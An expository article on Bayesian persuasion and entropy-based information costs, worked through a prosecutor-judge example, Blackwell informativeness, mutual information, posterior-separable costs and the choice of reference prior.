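# Entropy-based information costs in strategic communication and Bayesian persuasion

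## What are persuasion games, and where does the cost of information enter?

A persuasion game is an economic model in which a sender tries to influence a receiver's decision by controlling what the receiver can learn. The decision affects them both. Persuasion games belong to the theory of strategic communication, which studies how people exchange information when they want different things. Information usually requires laboratory time, legal fees or attention, though many of the standard models treat it as free. When economists include a cost, they commonly base it on how much uncertainty the information is expected to remove. They usually measure uncertainty with Shannon entropy, a quantity from communication theory that is highest when all possibilities are equally likely and zero when one is certain.

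Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, gives some everyday examples. A school may improve its students' job prospects by issuing only coarse grades, and Google can reduce congestion by giving drivers noisy information about traffic. This works even though the employers and drivers in these models are fully rational and know how the information was produced.

### States, signals and posteriors

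The state, written ω, is the fact that matters and that the receiver does not know: whether a defendant is guilty, say, or whether a drug works. Before any information arrives, sender and receiver share a belief about the state, the common prior μ0. A signal is a rule giving, for each state, the probabilities of the possible results. Statisticians call the same object an experiment. One result is a signal realization s, and π(s | ω) is its probability when the state is ω. On seeing s, the receiver moves from the prior to a posterior μs by Bayes' rule:

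μs(ω) = π(s | ω) μ0(ω) / Σω′ π(s | ω′) μ0(ω′)

The numerator is the probability that the state is ω and the result is s. The denominator is the probability of getting s at all.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) illustrates Bayes' rule with a medical test. One person in a hundred has a condition, and the test comes back positive for 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Out of 10,000 people, 95 with the condition and 495 without it test positive. A positive result therefore raises the probability of illness from 1% to 95/590, or about 16%. A negative result lowers it to 5/9,410, or about 0.05%.

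The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, equals the prior. The 590 positives include 95 cases and the 9,410 negatives include 5, which makes 100 in 10,000, the original 1%. The same is true for every signal. Multiplying μs(ω) by the probability of s cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule and leaves π(s | ω) μ0(ω). Summing over all realizations then gives μ0(ω), because the probabilities of the realizations in any one state add up to one. Liang's intuition is that someone who expects further information to change her mind in a particular direction should have changed it already.

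Economists call a distribution of posteriors Bayes plausible if it averages to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion* that for every Bayes-plausible distribution, some signal produces it. The signal π(s | ω) = μs(ω) τ(μs) / μ0(ω) yields posterior μs with probability τ(μs). So a sender who can choose any signal can choose any distribution of the receiver's posteriors, as long as it averages to the prior.

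### Cheap talk, disclosure and persuasion

What the sender can achieve depends heavily on the rules of communication. Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, in which a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge, makes it easy to compare different rules. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if her posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.5 (at exactly 0.5 she is indifferent and, by assumption, does what the prosecutor prefers). The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

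The first case is cheap talk, in which the sender knows the truth and can say anything at no cost, and the receiver cannot check it. In the founding model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the sender privately knows a number and in equilibrium reveals only which of several intervals it lies in. Under the model's assumptions, if the two parties settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals, the receiver does better the more similar their preferences are. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, identical interests allow full revelation, while exactly opposed interests leave both sides no better off than under babbling, where messages carry no information.

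The prosecutor example also ends in babbling. Every message he sends must give the same chance of conviction, or he would switch to a better one. If that chance were above zero, every message would have to leave the judge with a belief in guilt of at least 0.5, but her posteriors must average to the prior of 0.3. The chance is therefore zero, and she acquits everyone.

Under verifiable disclosure, the sender is still informed and may stay silent or be vague, but whatever he states must be true. In the version in Milgrom's (1981) *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman has data about his product and a buyer can tell when he is withholding some of it. The buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant. Likewise, a prosecutor who could prove guilt whenever the defendant was guilty would always do so. The judge would therefore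 infer innocence from silence and convict exactly the 30% who are guilty.

In Bayesian persuasion, the sender initially knows no more about the state than the receiver does. He publicly chooses a signal before anyone knows the state, and the receiver sees both the choice and the signal's realization. The sender is committed to this signal, so he cannot hide or distort the result. For example, a prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

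An earlier version of the paper, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009), fits all three settings into one model, which specifies the signal whose realization the sender sees and the cost to him of sending each message after each realization. In cheap talk, the signal reveals the state and every message is free. In disclosure, the signal also reveals the state, but true messages are free and false ones are infinitely costly. In persuasion, the signal can be anything, and the sender can report only its exact realization. Kartik (2008), *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, covers the intermediate case in which lies are possible but costly. The costs in these models all come from sending messages, whereas an information cost comes from learning something and can arise even when everyone is honest.

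### The prosecutor's best investigation

Signals are free in this example, so the prosecutor cares only about how often the judge convicts. An investigation that reveals nothing leads to no convictions, and one that reveals everything leads to a conviction 30% of the time. He can get more convictions with an investigation that reveals only some of the information.

The prosecutor can design an investigation with two possible results, g and i. A guilty defendant always produces g, and an innocent one produces g with probability x. After seeing g, the judge's posterior probability of guilt is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x), which is at least 0.5 when x is at most 3/7. The prosecutor wants x as large as possible, so he sets it at 3/7. The judge then convicts 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

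Liang illustrates this with ten defendants, three guilty and seven innocent, sorted into two bins. Full revelation puts only the three guilty defendants in the "convict" bin. Moving one innocent defendant into that bin lowers the probability of guilt there to 3/4, a second lowers it to 3/5, and a third to 1/2. The judge still convicts the whole bin in each case. A fourth would lower the probability to 3/7, and she would acquit everybody.

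No signal can make the judge convict more than 60% of the time. Suppose she convicts with probability p. Her posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.5 when she convicts and at least 0 otherwise, so its average is at least 0.5p. That average must equal the prior, 0.3, so p is at most 0.6.

When the judge acquits, she is certain the defendant is innocent, because the prosecutor would have done better to get any guilty defendant convicted. When she convicts, she is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting, because if she were any more confident of guilt, the prosecutor could get more innocent defendants convicted. Kamenica and Gentzkow extend both properties, with some qualifications, to persuasion problems in general. The investigation also has no value to the judge, since she decides seven cases out of ten correctly (three guilty defendants and four innocent ones), the same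 number as if she acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence.

### Concavification

A graph gives the same answer, and the graphical method also works for problems where the form of the signal is too hard to guess. The horizontal axis shows the judge's probability of guilt, μ, and the vertical axis shows the prosecutor's expected payoff at that belief, v̂(μ). The payoff is 0 when μ is below 0.5 and 1 when μ is 0.5 or higher.

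The concavification of v̂, written V, is the smallest concave function lying on or above v̂. Its graph looks like a string stretched tightly over the top of this step, rising in a straight line from the origin to the corner at (0.5, 1) and running level from there. So V(μ) = 2μ up to 0.5 and V(μ) = 1 beyond. At the prior of 0.3, V equals 0.6.

Why should the height of the string be the sender's best payoff? Take a signal that leads to two posteriors. The sender's expected payoff is a weighted average of the heights of v̂ at those two beliefs, and Bayes plausibility requires the same weights to average the beliefs themselves to μ0. So the payoff is the height, at μ0, of the straight line joining the two points on the graph. Every such line is available to him, since some signal produces every Bayes-plausible distribution, and the string is what he gets by always using the highest one. (With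 more than two posteriors he averages over more points, but he still can't get above the string.)

The ends of the line determine the best signal. Here they are at beliefs 0 and 0.5, which average to 0.3 with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The formula for π then gives π(g | innocent) = 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, as before.

In general, the sender gains from persuasion only if V lies strictly above v̂ at the prior. If the judge's prior had been 0.5 or higher, the prosecutor would have had nothing to gain. If v̂ is concave everywhere, the sender does best by revealing nothing, and if it is convex everywhere, he does best by revealing the state.

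### How much rests on commitment

The increase from 30% to 60% depends on the prosecutor's promise to abide by the investigation's result even if he doesn't like it. When the defendant is innocent, the investigation returns g with probability 3/7 and i with probability 4/7, but a prosecutor who could choose the result afterwards would always pick g. Kamenica and Lin generalized this problem in 2024. They proved that in standard cheap-talk games with finitely many states and actions, apart from knife-edge cases, a sender without commitment can match his commitment payoff only if some optimal outcome under commitment involves no randomness. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) reports this result and extends it to a class of disclosure games.

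Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the commitment assumption partly by pointing to existing disclosure and registration rules. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register clinical trials before enrolling anyone if they want a major medical journal to consider the results. They also show that it is enough for the choice of signal to be public and for messages about its result to be verifiable. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), however, the sender can privately run extra experiments after the public one and disclose only the outcomes he likes. He then gets less than the commitment payoff in every equilibrium if the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra experiments he can run, and if selective disclosure would still help him after the experiment that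 is optimal under full commitment. It seems best to read the 60% as a ceiling, since Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other communication game gives the sender a larger gain.

### When one signal is more informative than another

Assigning a cost to information requires some way to tell which signals contain more of it. Suppose a drug is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good drug cures a patient with probability 3/4 and a bad one with probability 1/4. A trial on two patients is at least as useful for any purpose as a trial on one, because anyone with the two-patient result can reproduce the one-patient trial by ignoring the second patient. One signal is Blackwell more informative than another if adding noise to the first can produce the second, where ignoring part of a signal counts as adding noise.

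Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, defined informativeness by usefulness instead. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it allows every pattern of expected losses that the other allows. The definitions agree. Blackwell proved this for two states in 1951 and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed a later restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

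Equivalently, a more informative signal spreads beliefs further apart around the same mean. The one-patient trial leaves the probability that the drug is good at 3/4 or 1/4, while the two-patient trial leaves it at 9/10, 1/2 or 1/10. Each posterior from the one-patient trial is a weighted average of posteriors from the two-patient trial. For example, 3/4 splits into 9/10 with probability 5/8 and 1/2 with probability 3/8. Because of this spread, any concave measure of uncertainty, including entropy, falls on average by at least as much under the more informative signal.

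Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank every pair of signals. For example, it doesn't rank a test that never flags the innocent but misses half the guilty against one that catches all the guilty but also flags half the innocent. A cost function has to assign a number to each test, and Blackwell's ordering doesn't determine which number should be higher.

More information also doesn't always help a particular user. Someone who only has to guess whether the drug is good will be right three times in four whether they observe one patient or two. With an entropy-based measure, observing the second patient still adds to the cost.

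### Three places for a cost

The sender may have to pay to generate information. Forensic tests and clinical trials cost money, and a prosecutor with a budget has to weigh extra convictions against the cost of investigating. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) assume that a signal's cost to the sender is proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty, and show that concavification can still be used to find the best signal.

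Alternatively, the receiver may pay to gather information of her own. Milgrom (1981) asked when a buyer should rely on a salesman and when she should pay to investigate for herself. The prosecutor's optimal signal when information is free is very vulnerable to such investigation. After seeing g, the judge is right only half the time, so she would pay up to 0.5 for a test that revealed whether the defendant was guilty. If she bought one every time, convictions would drop from 60% to 30%. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) combines the two costs in a model where public information is costly and receivers can verify the state before acting. Cheaper verification can lead the sender to disclose less, leave more for receivers to discover on their own, and benefit as a result.

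Finally, the receiver may incur a cost to take in what the sender provides. In Milgrom's simple version, the buyer can absorb only k of the salesman's N pieces of data and, in one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable. In *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019), the sender commits to a signal, and the receiver, who knows the signal but not yet its realization, chooses how accurately to perceive it. Her cost depends on both the signal and the accuracy she chooses. She perceives a noisier version of what he sent, so attending to it, unlike running her own test, cannot reveal anything his signal left out. Even a tiny cost of this kind defeats the prosecutor's plan, because the judge is right seven times in ten whether or not she reads his report. She will therefore leave it unread and acquit everyone.

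## How is a reduction in entropy turned into a price for a signal?

Economists fill the gap that Blackwell's ordering leaves by using entropy to measure how much a signal reduces someone's uncertainty on average. They multiply this reduction by a price per unit to get the signal's cost.

### Measuring uncertainty

The Shannon entropy of a belief μ is

H(μ) = −Σω μ(ω) ln μ(ω)

The quantity −ln μ(ω) is large when ω is unlikely, so it measures how surprising it would be to learn that ω is the true state. Entropy is the average surprise someone should expect from learning the truth. (A state with probability zero adds nothing, by convention.) With two states, one number describes the belief. If μ is the probability that a defendant is guilty, then:

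- H(0.5) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693
- H(0.8) = −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.500
- H(1) = 0

These figures are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Entropy falls slowly as a probability moves away from 0.5 and quickly as it nears 0 or 1. Moving from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 0.193 nats, while moving from 0.8 to certainty removes 0.500, more than two and a half times as much.

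Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proved that the entropy formula, unlike other hump-shaped curves, meets three requirements for a measure of uncertainty, and that it is the only formula that does, apart from the choice of unit. The measure should change continuously with the probabilities, rise with the number of possibilities when all are equally likely, and give the same total when a choice is split into stages. For example, a choice among three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 is equivalent to a fair coin toss followed, half the time, by a choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The entropy of the three-way choice should therefore be H(1/2) + ½H(2/3), and both sides equal 1.011 nats. Shannon put little weight on the proof, though, and thought the real justification was what the definition made it possible to show about communication.

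### From entropy to a cost

Take a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The calculation has five steps.

1. Fix a starting belief. At 50:50, the entropy is 0.693.
2. Find the posteriors and their probabilities. Bayes' rule gives a probability of guilt of 0.8 after one result and 0.2 after the other, and each result occurs half the time.
3. Average the entropies of the posteriors. Both are 0.500, so the average is 0.500.
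4. Subtract the average from the starting entropy: ln 2 − H(0.8) = 0.193 nats.
5. Multiply by k, the price per nat. If k = 2, the test costs 0.385.

In symbols, with τ(μs) for the probability of posterior μs and μ for the starting belief,

cost = k [H(μ) − Σs τ(μs) H(μs)]

A test that reveals nothing doesn't change the belief, so it costs nothing. A conclusive test from the same starting belief costs 0.693k, and the 80% test costs about 28% of that.

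Entropy has to fall only on average, so a particular result can raise it. When signals are free, the prosecutor's best investigation starts from a belief of 0.3, which has an entropy of 0.611. With probability 0.4 it proves innocence, and entropy drops to zero. With probability 0.6 it leaves the judge at 0.5, where entropy is 0.693, so she is more uncertain than before. Average entropy falls by 0.195 to 0.416, so the price is 0.195k. The 80% test from a 50:50 belief is quite a different investigation but has almost the same price.

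### Mutual information and Kullback–Leibler divergence

When the starting belief is the prior people actually hold, μ0, the expected fall in entropy is the mutual information between the state and the signal. It also equals an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences. The divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is

D(p‖q) = Σω p(ω) ln [p(ω) / q(ω)]

It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise.

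The proof takes one substitution. The posteriors average to the prior, so μ0(ω) = Σs τ(μs) μs(ω). Putting this in place of the μ0(ω) outside the logarithm gives

H(μ0) = −Σs τ(μs) Σω μs(ω) ln μ0(ω)

The average entropy after the signal is the same expression with ln μs(ω) in place of ln μ0(ω). Subtracting it leaves

H(μ0) − Σs τ(μs) H(μs) = Σs τ(μs) Σω μs(ω) ln [μs(ω) / μ0(ω)] = Σs τ(μs) D(μs‖μ0)

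For the 80% test, both posteriors have the same divergence from 50:50, which is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.193. Some economists start from divergence. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026), for instance, writes the standard attention cost directly as a price times the expected divergence of posterior from prior.

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction μs(ω)/μ0(ω) by τ(μs) gives the textbook formula for mutual information. The top becomes the probability that the state is ω and the result is s, and the bottom becomes what that probability would be if the state and the result were independent. The formula is symmetric in the state and the result, so learning the result removes as much uncertainty about the state as learning the state would remove about the result.

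The two calculations agree on average but can differ for a particular result. When the prosecutor's investigation moves the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0.5, entropy rises by 0.082, so the reduction in entropy is negative. The divergence is 0.087, and a divergence can never be negative. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) explains the agreement through decision problems. The paper defines uncertainty as what someone expects to lose by not knowing the state, and information as the value of a piece of news. If both measures come from the same decision problem, the expected fall in uncertainty equals the expected amount of information.

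Entropy can be derived from a forecasting problem. A forecaster announces a probability for each state and incurs a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability she gave to the true state. She minimizes her expected penalty by announcing her actual belief μ, and the minimum is H(μ). If news moves her belief from μ0 to μs, revising the forecast lowers her expected penalty by D(μs‖μ0).

### Other measures of uncertainty

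Other functions can replace entropy in the five steps. Gentzkow and Kamenica require only that the function, H, be concave and never negative, and they derive concavity from Blackwell's theorem. H is concave exactly when no signal raises H on average, whatever the starting belief.

If the measure of uncertainty were not concave, some signals would have a negative price. Suppose someone measures uncertainty about guilt by [μ(1 − μ)]². This is zero at certainty and highest at 50:50, as it should be, but its curve bends upwards near zero. At a belief of 0.1, the measure equals 0.0081. A signal that moves the belief to 0 or 0.2 with equal probability changes the measure to 0 or 0.0256, which average 0.0128. Measured uncertainty rises on average, so a prosecutor would earn money by running the test.

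Different measures can also give identical costs. Adding an affine function, such as 3 + 2μ, to H does not change the cost. The posteriors average to the starting belief, so the function's average over the posteriors equals its value at the starting belief, and the two added terms cancel. Gentzkow and Kamenica therefore normalize H to be zero whenever someone is certain of the state, so that each cost corresponds to only one measure.

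Their main alternative to entropy is residual variance, H(μ) = Σω μ(ω)(1 − μ(ω)). It is the expected squared error of the best forecast of which state is true, summed over the states. With two states it equals 2μ(1 − μ), which is 0.5 at 50:50 and 0.32 at a belief of 0.8. The 80% test removes 0.18 out of 0.5, or 36% of the uncertainty, compared with 28% under entropy. Entropy therefore assigns more of the cost of full certainty to the final step from 80% to 100%.

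### Uniformly posterior-separable costs

Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, named the family these costs belong to. A cost function is posterior separable if it assigns a cost to each posterior and the cost of a signal is the average of these costs, weighted by the probability of each posterior. The cost assigned to a posterior may depend on the prior. The function is uniformly posterior separable if the same measure of uncertainty H applies at every prior, so that the cost of moving from μ0 to μs is always k[H(μ0) − H(μs)].

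Mutual information is the best-known posterior-separable cost, and residual variance gives another. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) adds one based on Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the results respond to small changes in the state. Denti (2022), in *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*, calls posterior separability "nearly universal" in research on rational inattention, the theory that people choose what to learn by weighing better decisions against the cost of information. Part of the appeal of posterior separability is that an economist can subtract the cost of each posterior from the payoff at that belief and then use concavification as before.

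Using one measure throughout also means that the costs of learning in stages add up to the cost of learning everything at once. In the earlier drug trial, where one patient's result moves the belief from 1/2 to 3/4 or 1/4, observing that patient reduces entropy by 0.131 nats on average. Observing a second reduces it by another 0.099, and a trial that observes both at once reduces it by 0.230, the sum of the two. The costs always add up this way because the average entropy after the first patient is subtracted in the first stage and added in the second, so it cancels. The researcher therefore gains nothing by bundling the observations or splitting them up. The second patient still costs less than the first, although the procedure is identical, because the researcher has already learned something from the first.

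### A cost outside the family

Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example of a cost that looks reasonable but doesn't fit. There are two states, L and R, and the signal reports l or r. It correctly reports l in state L with probability ρL, and r in state R with probability ρR. The signal's cost is ρL + ρR.

A coin toss independent of the state is right half the time in each state, so it costs 1. A machine that always reports l also costs 1, since ρL = 1 and ρR = 0. Every useless signal costs exactly 1. This cost can't be an expected reduction in uncertainty, because a useless signal leaves the belief unchanged, which makes the reduction zero for any H.

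Shannon had rejected a similar way of counting. He considered a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with 1% of them wrong. Subtracting the uncertainty that remains after reception gives a rate of 919 bits a second. Counting only the correct digits would give 990, but the same method would give 500 for a line completely swamped by noise, where half the digits are right by luck and the recipient might as well toss a coin. Subtracting the remaining uncertainty gives zero for that line.

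A small correction makes Gentzkow and Kamenica's example fit their template. The corrected cost, |ρL + ρR − 1|, is zero for every useless signal. With a 50:50 prior, it equals the expected fall in 2 min(μ, 1 − μ), which is twice the chance of guessing the state wrongly. For the 80% test, both calculations give 0.6. The function 2 min(μ, 1 − μ) is concave but has a kink at 0.5, and kinks affect behaviour.

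### What separability assumes about choices

de Oliveira and Mensch (2026), in *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, work out which choices a posterior-separable cost implies. Someone first picks a menu of options, then learns about the state at a cost, and finally chooses from the menu. Two conditions on her preferences over menus are equivalent to a posterior-separable cost that is sufficiently smooth.

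One condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If neither of two sets of options makes a menu more valuable when added alone, then adding both shouldn't make it more valuable either.

In de Oliveira and Mensch's counterexample, two options are worthless individually but valuable together. There are two equally likely states, and the price of reaching posterior p is |p − 0.5| + (p − 0.5)², so a conclusive test costs 3/4. Doing nothing pays 0. Option a pays 19/16 in one state and −21/16 in the other, and option b does the reverse. If only a is available alongside doing nothing, a conclusive test yields 19/16 half the time, or 19/32 on average, which is less than it costs. No weaker test is worth buying either, and the same is true if only b is available. With both available, the conclusive test yields 19/16 in either state, leaving a profit of 7/16 (de Oliveira and Mensch print 3/8,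 which doesn't match their payoffs).

This function does assign a cost to each posterior, so the kink at the prior must cause the reversal. To use option a, the agent needs a signal that sometimes raises her belief, and since posteriors average to the prior, the signal must lower it at other times. When only a is available, the downward moves have no value to her. With a smooth cost such as entropy, she can make the cost of these moves negligible by choosing a signal that rarely raises her belief a lot and usually lowers it a tiny bit, because tiny moves away from the prior cost almost nothing. At a kink, even tiny moves cost an amount proportional to their size. A laboratory that sold only conclusive tests, at a flat fee of 3/4, would produce the same reversal.

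The other condition, ignorance equivalence, requires that for every menu there is a single option that is worth exactly as much as the menu and adds no value when included in it. This fails if the agent can do better by tossing a coin to decide whether to study the menu or take the single option. With a separable cost she can't, since learning half as often costs exactly half as much. De Oliveira and Mensch also show that if the cost is built the same way at every prior and both conditions hold at each prior, the cost must be uniformly posterior separable.

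These assumptions are demanding for a laboratory with set-up fees or bulk discounts. They seem more natural for attention, which people can give in small amounts, although Denti finds situations in experimental data where separability is not compelling even for attention.

### From telephone lines to forensic tests

Shannon studied the engineering problem of reproducing at one place a message selected at another, and set aside what messages mean. He defined the rate of transmission over a noisy line as the entropy of the message minus the entropy that remains after the signal is received. This difference is mutual information, and the highest rate a line can achieve is its capacity. Entropy has a special standing in communication because Shannon proved that suitable coding can send information at any rate below capacity with as few errors as desired, and that no method can do so above it.

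Economists took up the idea to explain why people respond slowly to news that is easy to get. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled a decision maker whose actions can depend on what she observes only through a channel of limited capacity, so she can't process all the information in front of her. This limit gives information a price, which Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, identifies as the shadow price of capacity, meaning how much better off she would be with slightly more capacity. Many later models drop the limit and charge a fixed price per nat.

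Gentzkow and Kamenica cite this literature when they bring entropy into persuasion, but their cost falls on a prosecutor who commissions an investigation. Sims had already warned against this use. He thought bits were a reasonable measure for human attention and telephone-line capacity, but probably not for costly investigation. A drug company's chief executive might order a clinical trial, ask a focus group to choose between two packages, or step outside to see if it's raining. If both answers to each question are equally likely in advance, each action yields one bit, even though their costs differ greatly.

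The objection is strongest against using a single price k for unrelated investigations. Within one kind of investigation, entropy might still describe how cost rises with accuracy, but Shannon's theorems about communication lines give no reason to expect it. The number of bits also depends on what people believed beforehand. If the forecast already gives a 95% chance of rain, stepping outside to check yields only 0.29 bits on average, but it takes the same effort whatever the forecast.

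## From which prior should the reduction be measured?

The cost of checking for rain varied with the forecast because a signal's cost is measured from a starting belief. If economists start from the prior people actually hold, the cost is mutual information, the usual choice in research on attention. This choice gives strange results for a forensic laboratory. From a prior of 0.5, the 80% test reduces entropy by 0.193 nats on average. From a prior of 0.01, it moves the probability to about 0.039 or 0.003, and the average reduction is only 0.008 nats. The technician does the same work in both cases, but the test costs more than 23 times as much from the first prior.

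The prior can even change which of two tests costs more. In the earlier pair that Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank, test X flags all guilty defendants and half the innocent ones, while test Y flags half the guilty and none of the innocent. The table gives their costs in nats at four priors.

| Test | Prior 0.01 | Prior 0.1 | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% test | 0.008 | 0.073 | 0.193 | 0.073 |
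| X | 0.007 | 0.064 | 0.216 | 0.129 |
| Y | 0.025 | 0.129 | 0.216 | 0.064 |
| Conclusive test | 0.056 | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.325 |

Y sometimes proves guilt, and X sometimes proves innocence. Y costs twice as much as X at a prior of 0.1 and half as much at 0.9. In this example, the entropy cost is higher for the test that can prove the less likely state.

### A fixed reference prior

Gentzkow and Kamenica avoid both problems by choosing one reference prior, μ*, and measuring the reduction from there, whatever the sender and receiver believe. Let p*(s) be the probability of result s for someone who starts from μ*, and let μ*s be that person's posterior after seeing it. The cost is then

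cost = k [H(μ*) − Σs p*(s) H(μ*s)]

They have in mind experiments such as drug trials, which need the same patients, doctors and pills whether or not an earlier study looked promising. If the cost depended on the actual prior, the earlier study would change the cost of the later trial and could change which of two trial designs was cheaper.

With a reference prior, the cost is mutual information in a hypothetical world where nature draws the state from μ*. It equals mutual information in the actual game, for every signal, only when μ* = μ0. (The two can agree by accident for a particular signal. The 80% test, for instance, costs the same at 0.1 and 0.9.)

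The investigation the prosecutor would choose if information were free returns g for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. It removes 0.195 nats of uncertainty on average when measured from the actual prior of 0.3. Under a uniform reference prior, g has probability 5/7 and leads to a posterior of 0.7, so the measured reduction is 0.693 − 5/7 × 0.611 = 0.257 nats. The prosecutor therefore pays 0.257k, although everyone's actual uncertainty falls by only 0.195 nats. The gap can be much wider. If everyone already thinks the probability of guilt is 0.01, a conclusive test removes 0.056 nats of actual uncertainty but costs 0.693k.

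The reference prior also affects the cost of learning in stages. In the earlier drug trial, the first patient removed 0.131 nats and the second a further 0.099. With a uniform reference prior, two separate one-patient trials cost 0.131k each, as they should if the procedure is identical. A single trial with both patients costs 0.230k, less than the 0.262k for two separate trials. The reference prior stops the price from varying with beliefs, but larger trials are still discounted in the model, whether or not a real laboratory would charge less for them.

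### Converting beliefs from one prior to another

To use a reference prior, an economist has to convert between the players' actual posteriors and the hypothetical ones. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) derives this conversion for a different purpose, which is to study a sender and receiver who openly disagree about the state but agree about how an experiment works.

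In one of their examples, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put effort into a project. The project's benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives the three values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. The politician runs a test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it isn't, the bureaucrat's expectation rises from 1.7 to 1.83. He gives this result a 60% chance, but the politician gives it a 90% chance, so she expects the test to raise his effort on average. A change of prior therefore alters both the posterior after each result and how likely each result seems beforehand.

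The same two changes occur when one of the two people is imaginary. Let p0(s) be the probability of result s under the actual prior. Bayes' rule gives

μs(ω) = π(s | ω) μ0(ω) / p0(s)

μ*s(ω) = π(s | ω) μ*(ω) / p*(s)

Dividing the second equation by the first cancels π(s | ω) and leaves

μ*s(ω) = μs(ω) × [μ*(ω) / μ0(ω)] × [p0(s) / p*(s)]

The hypothetical posterior must add up to one across the states. Summing both sides and rearranging gives the ratio of the two probabilities, which we can call w(μs):

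w(μs) = p*(s) / p0(s) = Σω μs(ω) μ*(ω) / μ0(ω)

The hypothetical posterior probability of each state is its original posterior probability times μ*(ω)/μ0(ω), divided by w(μs). The probability of reaching this hypothetical posterior is the probability of reaching the original one times w(μs). Neither formula contains the signal π, so anyone who knows both priors can convert a posterior without knowing what evidence led to it. Alonso and Câmara require the two priors to rule out the same states, if any, because otherwise one of the ratios could involve division by zero.

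With two states, converting the posteriors only requires rescaling the odds. Moving from a prior of 0.3 to one of 0.5 changes the prior odds of guilt from 3:7 to 1:1, so it multiplies all posterior odds of guilt by 7/3. After g, the judge's actual posterior is 0.5, or odds of 1:1, so the hypothetical posterior has odds of 7:3, or a probability of 0.7. Multiplying the probability of g by w(0.5) = 0.5 × 0.5/0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5/0.7 = 1.19 raises it from 0.6 to 5/7.

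In their 2013 draft, Gentzkow and Kamenica convert the posteriors but keep the actual probabilities when they rewrite the cost as an average over the players' posteriors. With those probabilities, the prosecutor's investigation would cost 0.693 − 0.6 × 0.611 = 0.327 nats, but their own definition gives 0.257. The converted posteriors, 0.7 and 0, would also average to 0.42 instead of the reference prior of 0.5. Multiplying the cost of each posterior by w(μs) corrects the mistake. Since w depends only on the posterior and the two priors, the sender's payoff after costs is still a function of the posterior, so concavification still works.

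An economist can also convert the payoffs instead of the beliefs. Someone with a prior of 0.3 whose information cost is measured from 0.5 chooses the same signal as someone with a prior of 0.5 whose payoffs are 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as large when the defendant is guilty and 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as large when the defendant is innocent. In the converted problem, the cost is ordinary mutual information. In *Experimental Cost of Information*, Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2022) use this change of payoffs to apply standard solutions from rational inattention to costs with a reference prior.

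### Can a price list for experiments produce the entropy cost?

Gentzkow and Kamenica object that measuring the reduction from the actual prior doesn't suit physical experiments. Denti and colleagues formalize this objection in a theorem. They start by assigning every signal a cost that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. A person who wants a particular distribution of posteriors chooses the least costly signal that produces it from her prior. This gives every distribution of posteriors a cost, and the theorem identifies which belief-based costs can arise this way.

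The condition, from Denti and colleagues' 2021 working paper, is that two distributions of posteriors must have the same cost whenever the same signals produce them from different priors. For example, the 80% test produces posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2 with equal probability from a prior of 0.5. From a prior of 0.01, it produces 0.039 with probability 0.206 and 0.003 with probability 0.794. Any cost function that meets the condition must assign both distributions the same cost, but mutual information assigns 0.193 to the first and 0.008 to the second.

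Even a cleverly chosen price list can't reproduce mutual information at every prior, because every signal would have to be free. Take any signal. The signals that can replace it are the same at every prior that gives each state some probability, so the lowest price among them is also the same. As the prior approaches certainty, entropy approaches zero. A signal can't remove more entropy than there is, so if the lowest price equalled mutual information, it would have to approach zero too. Since that price is the same at all these priors, it would have to be zero at all of them.

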